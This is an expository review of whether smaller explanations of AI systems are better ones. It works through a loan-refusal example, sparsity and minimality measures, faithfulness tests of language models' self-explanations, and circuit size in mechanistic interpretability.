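# Explanation size, redundancy and the quality of explanations

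## Explanations, their quality, and what a proxy is

An explanation of an AI system is an account of why the system produced a particular output or behaves in a particular way. Explainable AI is the field that builds such accounts. It exists because many machine-learning models are too complex for a person to follow from input to output, yet banks and hospitals use their outputs in decisions about people. An explanation may be a list of the input features that mattered most, a set of if-then rules, a highlighted passage of text, a diagram of the working parts of a neural network, or a few sentences of prose. Its size can be measured by counting the features, rules, parts or words, and researchers often treat smaller explanations as better.

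In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of work from philosophy and psychology, Miller (2018) treats an explanation as the answer to a why-question. The explanandum is the event, decision or behaviour to be explained. According to Miller, why-questions usually imply a contrast. For example, a rejected loan applicant wants to know why the bank refused the loan instead of granting it. Miller also reports that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and that they select one or two of its many causes as the explanation. Some selection is therefore unavoidable, and the difficulty is judging whether a given selection is good.

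### A refused loan

Suppose a lender refuses a loan if the applicant has a low income, or has both high debt and a missed payment. Otherwise, it grants the loan. The lender refuses an applicant who has all three problems, and she asks why.

"Your income is low" is a sufficient answer, because under this rule low income leads to refusal whatever else the file contains. No smaller answer would work, because it would give no reason. But suppose she finds a better-paid job and applies again. The lender still refuses her, because her debt is still high and the missed payment is still on record. The table shows what happens with several letters the lender might have sent.

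| Faults named in the letter | Number of faults | Enough for refusal by themselves? | Loan granted once she has put them all right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | Yes | No |
| Debt | 1 | No | No |
| Debt, missed payment | 2 | Yes | No |
| Income, debt | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Income, debt, missed payment | 3 | Yes | Yes |

In the letter that names income and debt, low income is enough to justify the refusal without any mention of debt. But the applicant needs to know about the debt, because fixing only their income would lead to a second refusal. Whether such content counts as redundant therefore depends on the explanation's purpose, as the section on redundancy discusses.

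The rule is a toy, but lenders do have to write such letters. In the United States, a creditor that turns down an applicant must give its principal reasons. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on this duty, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor", and the creditor may not leave out any principal reason. The commentary sets no fixed number, but it treats size as a guide to helpfulness, stating that more than four reasons are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that neither the statutes nor the regulation defines "principal reason" precisely. It is therefore debatable whether the letter that names only income would meet the requirement.

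### Four senses of quality

A researcher who calls one explanation better than another may mean that it is more faithful, that people prefer it, that people perform a task better with it, or that it is more useful for a later decision. The loan case is simple enough to show how an explanation can be better in one of these ways without being better in the others.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the model's output. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures are easy to apply to the loan. *Sufficiency* keeps only the inputs that the explanation names and records how far the model's score for its output falls; a smaller fall is better. *Comprehensiveness*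 deletes the named inputs instead, and a larger fall is better. Suppose the score is 1 for refusal and 0 for approval, and deleting a fault means replacing it with a clean entry. For "Your income is low", the output is still a refusal whether we keep only the low income or delete it. The fall is 0 in both cases, which is perfect sufficiency but the worst comprehensiveness a letter can have under this rule. The letter that names income and debt does as well as possible on both measures.

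So the one-reason letter is true, but whether it is faithful depends on whether one reads it as saying that low income was sufficient for the refusal or that it was necessary. Changing one fault at a time does not settle this either, because the loan is still refused after any single fault is fixed, and the test therefore gives no weight to any of the three. Shanklin and colleagues make the same observation about a penalty that either of two factors can trigger. One can at least look up the rule for the loan, but nobody can directly observe the decision process of a large neural network, so researchers assess faithfulness through indirect measures, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes.

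Preference is whether people say an explanation is good, satisfying, clear or convincing. Suppose that the lender had written, "You have banked with us for too short a time." The applicant might find this clear and reasonable, but it would be false, because the rule does not depend on how long anyone has been a customer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to people, and warn against confusing it with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but does not reflect that reasoning may be the worst case. Readers cannot rely on their own judgement to catch the error because, Jacovi and Goldberg argue, anyone who understood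 the model well enough to check an explanation against it would not need the explanation.

Task performance is what people can do with an explanation, and researchers measure it by accuracy or time on a task. A new loan officer, for example, might have to predict the lender's decisions from applicants' files. Three faults, each present or absent, make eight possible files, and the rule refuses five of them. An officer who has read only "Your income is low", and takes that for the whole rule, predicts seven of the eight correctly. The full rule would let the officer predict all eight, but it would take longer to read. The officer's one error is on the file with adequate income, high debt and a missed payment, which is the file the applicant will submit after her change of job. An explanation can therefore help an officer predict most decisions and still fail the applicant who received it.

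High task performance does not guarantee faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and so make better decisions than they would without highlights, even though the highlights don't reflect how the system reached its answers. The system is fictional, but a real one could have the same effect if its explanations merely tended to look more convincing when its answers were right.

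Usefulness for a later decision concerns what happens after the person has put the explanation down. The border with task performance is not sharp, since applying again for a loan is a task too. The difference is that the reader must first choose to act, and that the result depends on the world and not just on the reader's understanding. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, give this a formula for explanations that recommend an action:

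usefulness = average over people of (Follows × Benefit)

"Follows" is 1 if the person acts on the recommendation and 0 if not, and "Benefit" is what the person gains by acting on it. If the applicant reads "Your income is low" as advice to earn more, the benefit is zero because the lender will refuse her again, and the product stays at zero however many people follow the advice. "Raise your income and pay down your debt" requires more, so fewer people may manage it. If one in five did, and the loan were worth £1,000 to each of them, the product would average £200.

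Useful advice can be an incomplete account of the decision. Barocas and colleagues separate reasons that justify a refusal from guidance on how to obtain a different answer next time. Such guidance is often a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives a standard example, in which an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 learns that she would have received the loan with £45,000. For the applicant with three faults, a higher income alone would not have been enough. A true counterfactual would name income and debt, and it could omit the missed payment. If she followed it, she would get her loan without learning that the missed payment still counted against her. If she later let her debt grow again, the next refusal would surprise her.

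These divergences also arise outside the toy rule. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in refusal letters. It compares the applicant's risk score with that of an approved reference applicant, divides the difference among the applicant's faults, and lists the faults with the largest shares. In their illustration, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently. The procedure splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a letter with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy use of credit would lower the score by the full 4, more than correcting either fault listed. If the entry for credit use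 were an error, nothing in the letter would prompt the applicant to check it. A letter listing credit use and late payments would be the same size, so counting reasons would not distinguish the two letters.

### Proxies and the three levels of evaluation

A proxy is an easily computed quantity that researchers use in place of one that is hard to measure. The number of reasons in a refusal letter becomes a proxy when someone treats it as a measure of how good the letter is.

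One reason for using proxies is that even a simple experiment with people takes time, money and often the approval of an ethics board, as Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) observe in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. Kenny and colleagues add that such experiments are hard to reproduce. The other reason is that an algorithm that generates explanations may have to compare thousands of candidates before it returns one. People cannot rate them all along the way, so the algorithm needs a number to optimise. For instance, methods for counterfactual explanations often look for the smallest number of features whose change would alter the outcome.

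For the refused applicant, such a method would find that at least two changes are necessary and that either of two pairs would work: income and debt, or income and the missed payment. Both pairs have size two, so the count gives no reason to prefer one, even though she can pay down a debt but cannot go back and make a payment she missed. Kenny and colleagues complain more generally that people often cannot act on the advice in explanations that optimise the count, or do not find it convincing enough to follow.

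It is not certain how far the field relies on substitutes for human judgement, but the available figures suggest that most papers on explainable AI offer no evidence from people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large publication database. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had tested their explanations with people. The true share is probably higher, since the published search terms do not include "user study", a common name for this kind of test. Suh and colleagues answer that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share only to 7%. They also cite an earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one paper in five had evaluated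 its method with users. Some of the papers without a test claimed or implied that their explanations were obviously understandable because they were concise.

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels, and their scheme is still in use. In *application-grounded* evaluation, the intended users do the real task with the explanation. For example, doctors diagnose patients, and the researcher records whether they diagnose better. For the loan, the researcher would send different letters to refused applicants and record who later obtains credit. Studies at this level tend to be small. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) tried out a tool for comparing explanations on German credit data and on weather data. They describe their evaluation, which had three participants, as closest to this level.

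*Human-grounded* evaluation also uses people, but on a simplified task that lay volunteers can do. In one version, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, participants receive an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, much as the loan officer did with the eight files. In another, participants see two explanations and choose the one they find better. Forward simulation measures task performance and the forced choice measures preference, so a study described as "human-grounded" may have tested either sense of quality.

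*Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses a formal definition instead of human participants. A researcher might show, for example, that a new method produces a model that uses fewer features than its rivals do. Explanation size belongs to this level, because anyone can count the reasons in a letter without consulting its readers. *XAI-Arena* (2026) likewise lists compactness among the automated measures, which require no human input. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level of evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the formal definition is suitable.

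They did not think size had met that condition. Their paper lists the number of units in an explanation among the hypotheses still to test, next to the suggestion that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model if it confirms facts they know. More recently, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reported that analysts were less confident when their explanations concentrated on few features. It remains to be settled whether a smaller size indicates a better explanation, in which sense of better, and how one would know. The loan case gives a reason to expect the answer to differ from one sense of quality to another, since the same one-line letter was sufficient, accurate for seven files out of eight, and worthless to the applicant who acted on it.

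## What explanation size measures

A refusal letter divides naturally into reasons, so its size is easy to measure by counting them. Other explanations consist of rules, scores, diagrams or prose, and researchers measure each type in different units. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications that proposed automated measures of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Explanation size is the third-largest group, with 51 publications.

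### Units for each type of explanation

The table lists the usual units and applies them to the loan case where possible.

| Type of explanation | Usual units | Size for the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Rule set | Rules, or terms (single conditions) | 2 rules with 3 terms |
| Decision tree | Depth, nodes or leaves | 3 questions deep, with 4 leaves |
| Feature attribution | Features with a score above some threshold | Depends on the method and the threshold |
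| Free text | Words or sentences | 4 words for "Your income is low" |
| Counterfactual | Features changed | 2, such as income and debt |
| Graph | Nodes and edges | 7 nodes and 6 edges, if we draw the tree as a graph |
| Any stored explanation | Bytes in a compressed file | Depends on the encoding |

The rule set and the tree describe the same decisions, so comparing sizes across types means little. Even within one type, the result depends on how researchers combine the units. Some report the total number of terms in a rule set and others report the average per rule. If the lender also refused anyone under 18, the total would rise from 3 terms to 4, but the average would fall from 1.5 to 1.33.

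For free text, Dembinsky and colleagues suggest counting words or sentences, though they found no publication proposing this. A word count depends on phrasing. "The income you have declared falls below the level that we require" has three times as many words as "Your income is low" but gives the same reason.

A counterfactual can be small because it changes few features (*sparsity*) or because it changes them by small amounts (*proximity*). A rise in income from £30,000 to £45,000 and a rise from £30,000 to £30,001 each change one feature, but only the second would be easy to achieve.

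Some explanations are graphs, such as the circuits that researchers extract from neural networks, and their size is usually the number of components or connections. Compressed file size can be used for any type of explanation, on the reasoning that an explanation with few important elements compresses well. But a completely uniform explanation also compresses well. A heat map that gave every pixel of an image the same weight would compress to almost nothing, although it would single out no part of the image.

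### Sparsity in feature attributions

A feature attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to the output. Many scores may be tiny but not zero, so researchers often count only those above a threshold. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025), for example, reports the share of words or word fragments in a text whose score is at least 0.1 in absolute value.

Suppose the loan file has a fourth entry, how long the applicant has been a customer, which the rule ignores. The Shapley value, a common attribution method, adds the applicant's entries one at a time in every possible order and averages the change in output that each one makes. For the applicant with all three faults, it gives 2/3 to low income, 1/6 each to debt and the missed payment, and 0 to time as a customer. If only features with values above a threshold count, this explanation has three features at a threshold of 0.1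 and one at 0.2.

A sparsity ratio avoids the threshold:

sparsity ratio = (sum of absolute scores) / √(sum of squared scores)

The ratio is the L1 norm divided by the L2 norm. If one of four features has a score of 1 and the others have 0, the ratio is 1/1 = 1. If all four have a score of 1, it is 4/√4 = 2. A lower value means a sparser explanation. For *d* features, the ratio ranges from 1 to √*d*.

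Another common choice is the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) applied it to attributions. It runs in the opposite direction, so that a higher value means a sparser explanation. If a₍ₖ₎ is the *k*-th smallest absolute score, then

Gini index = 1 − 2 × Σ (a₍ₖ₎ / L1 norm) × (d − k + 0.5) / d

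| Scores for income, debt, missed payment, time as customer | Non-zero scores | L1/L2 ratio | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| 2/3, 1/6, 1/6, 0 | 3 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Each measure gives the two explanations in the middle rows the same value, although one explanation has two features and the other has three. Sparsity describes how unevenly the weight is distributed, not how much there is to read. The two measures can also diverge. If the lender's file had 96 more entries that the rule ignored, the L1/L2 ratio of the half-and-half explanation would stay at 1.41 but its Gini index would rise from 0.5 to 0.98, even though the applicant would still read the same two reasons.

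Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, checked fifteen measures against six criteria and found that only the Gini index met all of them. The criteria express intuitions about how a measure of sparsity should behave and do not involve readers. *Smaller is Better* (2025), which evaluates explanations of AI systems in vehicles, nevertheless asserts that a higher Gini index makes explanations easier to understand. It presents the index as an alternative to human judgement that needs no human validation.

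### Four kinds of minimal explanation

Researchers often describe an explanation as "minimal", but the word has several meanings. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define four of them for circuits, and the definitions carry over to any explanation that consists of separate parts. All four require the explanation to be faithful under a condition that the researcher chooses. From weakest to strongest, a faithful explanation is:

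- *quasi-minimal* if it has at least one part whose removal would make it unfaithful;
- *locally minimal* if the removal of any single part would make it unfaithful;
- *subset-minimal* if the removal of any part or combination of parts would make it unfaithful;
- *cardinally minimal* if no faithful explanation has fewer parts.

In the loan example, an explanation counts as faithful if the faults it lists guarantee a refusal whatever else the file contains. Low income alone is cardinally minimal, because the only smaller explanation is the empty one, which doesn't guarantee a refusal. High debt with a missed payment is larger but still subset-minimal, because neither fault guarantees a refusal on its own. Low income with high debt is only quasi-minimal, because low income is needed but high debt can be dropped. The list of all three faults isn't even quasi-minimal, because any two of them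 guarantee a refusal.

In this example, every locally minimal explanation is also subset-minimal because the condition is *monotonic*, meaning that adding parts to a faithful explanation never makes it unfaithful. If removing one part makes an explanation unfaithful, removing more parts cannot make it faithful again.

Local and subset minimality can differ when the condition isn't monotonic. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, a small network combines the outputs of its components by "exclusive or", which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The network's output always equals its second input. One of its components copies the second input, and two others each copy the first. The two copies of the first cancel out, so these three components together reproduce the network's output. Removing any one of the three breaks the match, but removing both copies of the first input leaves a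 component that gives the right output by itself. The set of three is therefore locally minimal but not subset-minimal, and a researcher who tested only single removals would conclude that all three were necessary.

The stronger kinds of minimality are harder to find. For an explanation drawn from *n* parts, Hadad and colleagues show that a binary search can find a quasi-minimal one with a number of faithfulness checks that grows only as the logarithm of *n*, while their method for finding a locally minimal one may need a number that grows as *n*². A common shortcut is to start with all the parts and go through them once, dropping each one the explanation doesn't need. If the condition is monotonic, the result is subset-minimal, but which subset-minimal explanation it finds may depend on the order in which the parts are tried. For example, a lender who starts with all three faults and tries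 to drop income first ends up with debt and the missed payment, while one who tries to drop debt first and then the missed payment ends up with income alone.

Minimality also depends on what the explanation is for. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of explanation. An *abductive* explanation is a minimal set of features sufficient to keep the output, and a *contrastive* explanation is a minimal set whose change is sufficient to alter it. The letter that names income and debt contains more than it needs as an abductive explanation, but it is cardinally minimal as a contrastive one because the applicant has to change at least two things to get the loan.

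### The arguments for small explanations

Dembinsky and colleagues prefer small explanations because people have limited memory and struggle with too much information, so short explanations should be easier to understand. They cite, among other work, a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. But they say that only evaluation with people can establish whether an explanation is interpretable, and that parsimony, their name for conciseness, is a proxy for this.

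The premise about memory is plausible, but it supports a ceiling on size more than a general preference for less. If a reader can comfortably hold four reasons in mind, cutting a letter from three reasons to one frees capacity that the reader did not need. One measure in the review takes this form. It ignores the first *k* units and counts only the excess:

penalty = max(0, size − k)

With *k* = 4, every letter in the loan example has a penalty of zero, so the choice between them must depend on something else. The argument also assumes that readers hold in mind the same units that are counted, but an image explanation may highlight thousands of pixels that a viewer sees as one dog. Someone who has the letter in front of them also doesn't need to memorise it.

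*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* similarly connects sparsity with cognitive load, on the grounds that sparsity determines how much information users must process. The analysts in its study were less confident with concentrated explanations, which suggests that less information is not always better. However, confidence is not the same as understanding, and experiments that vary the length of rule sets test the memory argument more directly.

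Another argument appeals to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the explanation with the fewest elements. Canizales and colleagues cite it as a reason to look for short explanations. The idea of minimum description length makes the principle quantitative. It recommends the hypothesis with the smallest total of two costs:

total length = bits to state the rule + bits to list its exceptions

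"Always refuse" is wrong about three of the eight possible loan files. There are 56 ways to choose three files from eight, so identifying the exceptions takes log₂ 56, or about 5.8 bits. "Refuse if income is low" is wrong about one file, which takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits to identify. The full rule has no exceptions. With only eight decisions to describe, the full rule may not be worth its extra length. But for a thousand applicants spread evenly across the files, listing the individual exceptions to the income rule would take about 540 bits, whereas the lender has to state the full rule only once. A shorter explanation therefore reduces the total description length only if it saves more bits than are needed to identify its errors.

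Applying the razor to explanations of AI systems raises two further problems. First, the length of a description depends on its language. If lenders had a single word for "high debt with a missed payment", that reason would shrink from two terms to one without becoming any easier to satisfy. Second, scientists usually apply the razor to competing hypotheses that fit the evidence about equally well. A trained model's decision process may really be complicated, and a short account of it is not more likely to be accurate just because it is short.

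The remaining argument is that smaller explanations are more general. This is partly a matter of logic, because removing a condition from a rule never reduces the number of cases it covers. Low income appears in four of the eight loan files, and high debt with a missed payment appears in two.

Canizales and colleagues tested the relationship on image classifiers. They searched the models' internal representations for concepts such as "harbour" and "forest", erased combinations of them, and recorded whether the classification changed. They then measured each explanation's coverage. For a behaviour such as correctly classifying photographs of ships, coverage is the share of images with that behaviour to which the explanation applies. Explanations with one or two concepts had higher coverage than those with three or more. For most of the behaviours they explored, ten or fewer explanations were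 enough to cover all the images.

The search design may have enlarged the difference. The exhaustive search stopped at two concepts, so larger explanations had to come from a different procedure, which ran for at most 250 steps per image. The researchers also tested the explanations found on one image against the others, but whenever part of a larger explanation was sufficient on an image, they kept only that part. Larger explanations were therefore not counted for those images. The researchers justified the two-concept limit partly by the finding that short explanations had the highest coverage, which is somewhat circular.

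High coverage also doesn't guarantee that an explanation makes sense. Among the explanations for one model's correct classifications of satellite images of annual crops, the five with the highest coverage included the single concepts "fairy" and "coal". These may indicate a fault in the model or in the method for finding concepts, but they wouldn't help a reader understand what the model had recognised in a field. In the loan case, "low income" has higher coverage than "high debt and a missed payment", but only the debt and missed payment explain why the applicant's second application failed.

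### Size without faithfulness

All of these arguments are about comparing explanations that already explain something. If size were the only criterion, the best explanation would be an empty one. The threshold count in *Gender Bias in Explainability* has this problem. Lower values are better, but the paper has to make an exception for zero, which would mean that no word had received a high score.

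Even if the empty explanation is ruled out, a wrong explanation can still score well on size. An attribution that put all its weight on the applicant's time as a customer would have an L1/L2 ratio of 1, the best possible value, although the rule ignores that entry. Dembinsky and colleagues give the example of an explanation that names the same concept for every input, which is concise and perfectly consistent but unlikely to be correct. They recommend checking faithfulness, which they call fidelity, before size.

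Attribution methods can look sparse because they miss important features. *GANMEX* (2020) compared methods that explain why an image classifier chose one class over another. One of them, integrated gradients, scores each pixel by comparison with a baseline image. A pixel that has the same value in both images always scores zero, however much the classifier relies on it. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients was about as sparse as the best alternatives, but *GANMEX* suggests that this may be partly because it wrongly hid some key features.

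*False Sense of Security* (2023) shows that the choice of method can depend on whether one considers faithfulness. It evaluated explanations for classifiers that detect domain names generated by malware. A variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network to the inputs, gave the sparsest explanations. But integrated gradients did best when the paper combined sparsity and fidelity in one score.

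### Verbosity in language models' explanations of themselves

Faithfulness measures can fail in the opposite way, by giving a perfect score to an explanation that includes everything. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in 75 language models from 13 families. The models answered classification questions and explained their answers in prose. The researchers inserted a word into each question, ran the model again, and recorded whether the answer changed and whether the new explanation mentioned the word.

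A model was asked whether a description of a man sweeping the ground implied that he was outdoors. The model was almost certain that the description did not settle the matter. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building" in the description, the model switched to "yes" with a probability of 93.8%. Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not the word "greyish", so a reader could not have told from it what had changed the answer.

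In 2023, Atanasova and colleagues introduced an earlier test, which measures how many of the inserted words that changed the answer are mentioned in the explanation. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question as its explanation. Siegel and colleagues' version, phi-CCT, instead measures the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Repeating the question no longer helps, because the explanation then mentions every inserted word, whether or not it changed the answer.

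The correlation is also sensitive to explanation length. Suppose a model can write in two styles. Its concise explanations mention 40% of the inserted words that mattered and 5% of those that did not, while its comprehensive explanations mention 90% and 50%. If half the inserted words mattered, the correlations are 0.42 for the concise style and 0.44 for the comprehensive one. If only one in ten mattered, they are 0.38 and 0.24. The concise style now scores much higher, although the explanations are equally informative in both cases. Siegel and colleagues found that randomly inserted words rarely change a model's answer, so their correlation test will tend to favour concise explanations because of how the researcher chose the words.

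The researchers' solution is a measure called F-AUROC. They ask the same model for explanations of different lengths and plot each length as a point, with the share of unimportant words mentioned on one axis and the share of important words mentioned on the other. F-AUROC is the area under the outer boundary of these points. The imaginary model would score 0.78 however many of the inserted words mattered. A model whose explanations carried no information about which words mattered would be expected to score 0.5.

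Larger and more capable models were more faithful on all the measures, and F-AUROC was the most strongly related to capability. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so the trend may not extend to today's leading systems. The tests check only whether a word appears in the explanation, so a model would still receive credit for mentioning "greyish" even if it denied that the word made any difference.

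*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) turns the same idea into a training method. The model receives a reward of 1 if its explanation mentions the changed factor when that factor influenced the decision, or omits it when it had no influence, and 0 otherwise. The reward therefore penalizes leaving out an influential factor as much as including an irrelevant one, and it has no separate term for length.

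## Circuit size and sparsity in explanations of neural networks

A language model's explanation of its own answer can leave out whatever changed that answer, as in the "greyish building" example. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead look for explanations in a network's internal computations. They often explain a behaviour with a circuit, and usually look for the smallest one that still performs the behaviour.

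### How researchers find and score a circuit

Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Every component takes its input from the residual stream, a shared running total, and adds its output to that total. Researchers can therefore draw the network as a graph, with an edge from each component to every later component that receives its output.

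The search for a circuit then has four steps:

1. Choose a behaviour and write prompts that test it. A common choice is indirect object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should give "Mary" a higher probability than "John".
2. Choose a candidate set of edges and *ablate* the rest, which means replacing the signals on them. The replacement may be zero, an average over ordinary text, or the signal from a similar prompt with a different correct answer.
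3. Run the model and check that it performs the task about as well as before.
4. Remove more edges and repeat until performance falls below a chosen threshold. The size of the circuit is the number of edges in the last candidate that passed.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to automate this search. The ACDC algorithm repeatedly removes the edges whose ablation has the least effect, and faster methods estimate these effects without running every ablation. Researchers may also run the reverse test, ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact. If performance collapses, the circuit is necessary as well as sufficient.

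A circuit's size depends on how researchers draw the model's graph. GPT-2, a small language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 2,041 possible edges in *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) but about 32,500 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026). One reason is that *Circuit Condensation* treats all the attention heads in a layer as sharing a single input, while *All Circuits Lead to Rome* gives each head its own incoming edges. A circuit of 100 edges would be about 5% of the first graph and 0.3% of the second.

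Many studies also leave more edges intact in the third step than they count in the fourth. If they select one outgoing edge of a component, they keep all of its outgoing edges during the test. In experiments by Makou and colleagues, this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A circuit can therefore appear both small and accurate even when the counted edges could not perform the task alone.

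A circuit may also pass the performance check while explaining little about the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that the hand-built circuits it examined, and those from most of the automated methods, preserved most of the correct behaviour but accounted poorly for the errors.

### Weight-sparse transformers

If a network spreads a behaviour over many components, even a perfect search will return a large circuit. To encourage small circuits, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained sparse transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). At every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

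To measure circuit size, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of some code. In one, it has to close a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they trained a mask that switched parts of the network on or off, penalizing both errors and the number of parts left on. They fixed each switched-off part at its average activation over the training text. The mask had to reach a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct continuation. They then counted the remaining edges and averaged the counts across tasks. Each edge is a single non-zero weight, a much finer unit than a connection between attention heads.

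The fixed loss matters because researchers can always shrink a circuit by accepting more errors. Gao and colleagues compared the sparse model with a dense one that predicted the training text about equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Ablating these circuits severely harmed performance, so they were also necessary. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match frontier models.

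A different choice of ablation could have made the circuits look better than they were. In another task, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that gave the variable the same name but a different type. If they had replaced signals with those from the paired prompt, the part of the circuit that copies the name would have received an identical signal, and removing it would have seemed harmless. In early experiments, such replacements made good scores easier to obtain but gave unsatisfying circuits, which is one reason the researchers replaced signals with averages instead.

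Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". They therefore interpreted circuits for three tasks by hand, which took about one researcher-day each. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

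The researchers put the circuit for nested lists to a more demanding test by using it to predict a mistake. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the text so far, and closes two lists if the average is high enough. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a code comment had the opposite effect, making the model close too many brackets.

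These successful predictions are good evidence that the explanation captured how the model handled brackets, but they are not evidence that the circuit was understandable because it was small. The researchers chose the three tasks for their apparent simplicity, and all three circuits came from sparse models, so the study did not compare any of them with a larger circuit for the same task. The researchers also interpreted circuits from models they had built themselves and did not test whether anyone else could use their descriptions.

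The manual work also leaves some doubt about faithfulness. In the bracket circuit, a later layer amplified the signal from an earlier one. The researchers removed the later part by hand and scaled up the earlier signal to compensate. This made the circuit easier to follow but left out something the full model uses. They acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass *causal scrubbing*, a stricter test than average ablation. It replaces activations that the explanation treats as irrelevant with values from other texts, and swaps activations that the explanation treats as equivalent.

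A small circuit may also describe only a fraction of what its components do. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them.

### Testing a circuit exhaustively

Senthil Kumar gives another reason to want small circuits, which is that size determines which tests are feasible. To prove that no smaller part of a circuit with *n* edges would suffice, researchers have to test all 2ⁿ subsets of its edges. To find out whether the edges depend on one another, they have to ablate all *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The table shows how long these tests would take at one per second.

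| Edges | Subsets | Time for all subsets | Pairs | Time for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 8,192 | 2.3 hours | 78 | 78 seconds |
| 30 | About 1.07 billion | 34 years | 435 | 7 minutes |
| 400 | 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ | Far longer than the age of the universe | 79,800 | 22 hours |

Senthil Kumar's Circuit Condensation makes circuits smaller by changing the model. Each round removes the edges that seem least important, then trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to reproduce the original model's outputs using the remaining edges. It keeps a cut only if task accuracy falls by no more than 0.05 and the model's general ability to predict text stays within a 5% tolerance. In 30 of 32 combinations of task and model, the resulting circuit was smaller than the one found by the strongest established method that leaves the weights unchanged. The average reduction was about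 eightfold.

Nineteen of the circuits had 13 edges or fewer, and Senthil Kumar tested every subset of each. Eleven were subset-minimal, as defined in the previous section. The other eight contained removable edges, and in the worst case the procedure had kept 12 edges where three were enough. The tests covered only subsets of each circuit, so they don't rule out a smaller circuit elsewhere in the network.

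Researchers can test a circuit exhaustively without understanding it. A computer can establish that three edges are sufficient, and that none can be dropped, without anyone knowing what information passes along them. Senthil Kumar's edges connect whole attention heads and MLPs, so the edge count excludes the computation inside these components and inside the adapter.

A circuit can also be at least partly understood even when testing all its subsets is infeasible. In their original work on indirect object identification, Wang and colleagues assigned named roles to 26 attention heads in GPT-2, such as moving the correct name to the output. They could not feasibly test every subset of this circuit, so they relied on samples.

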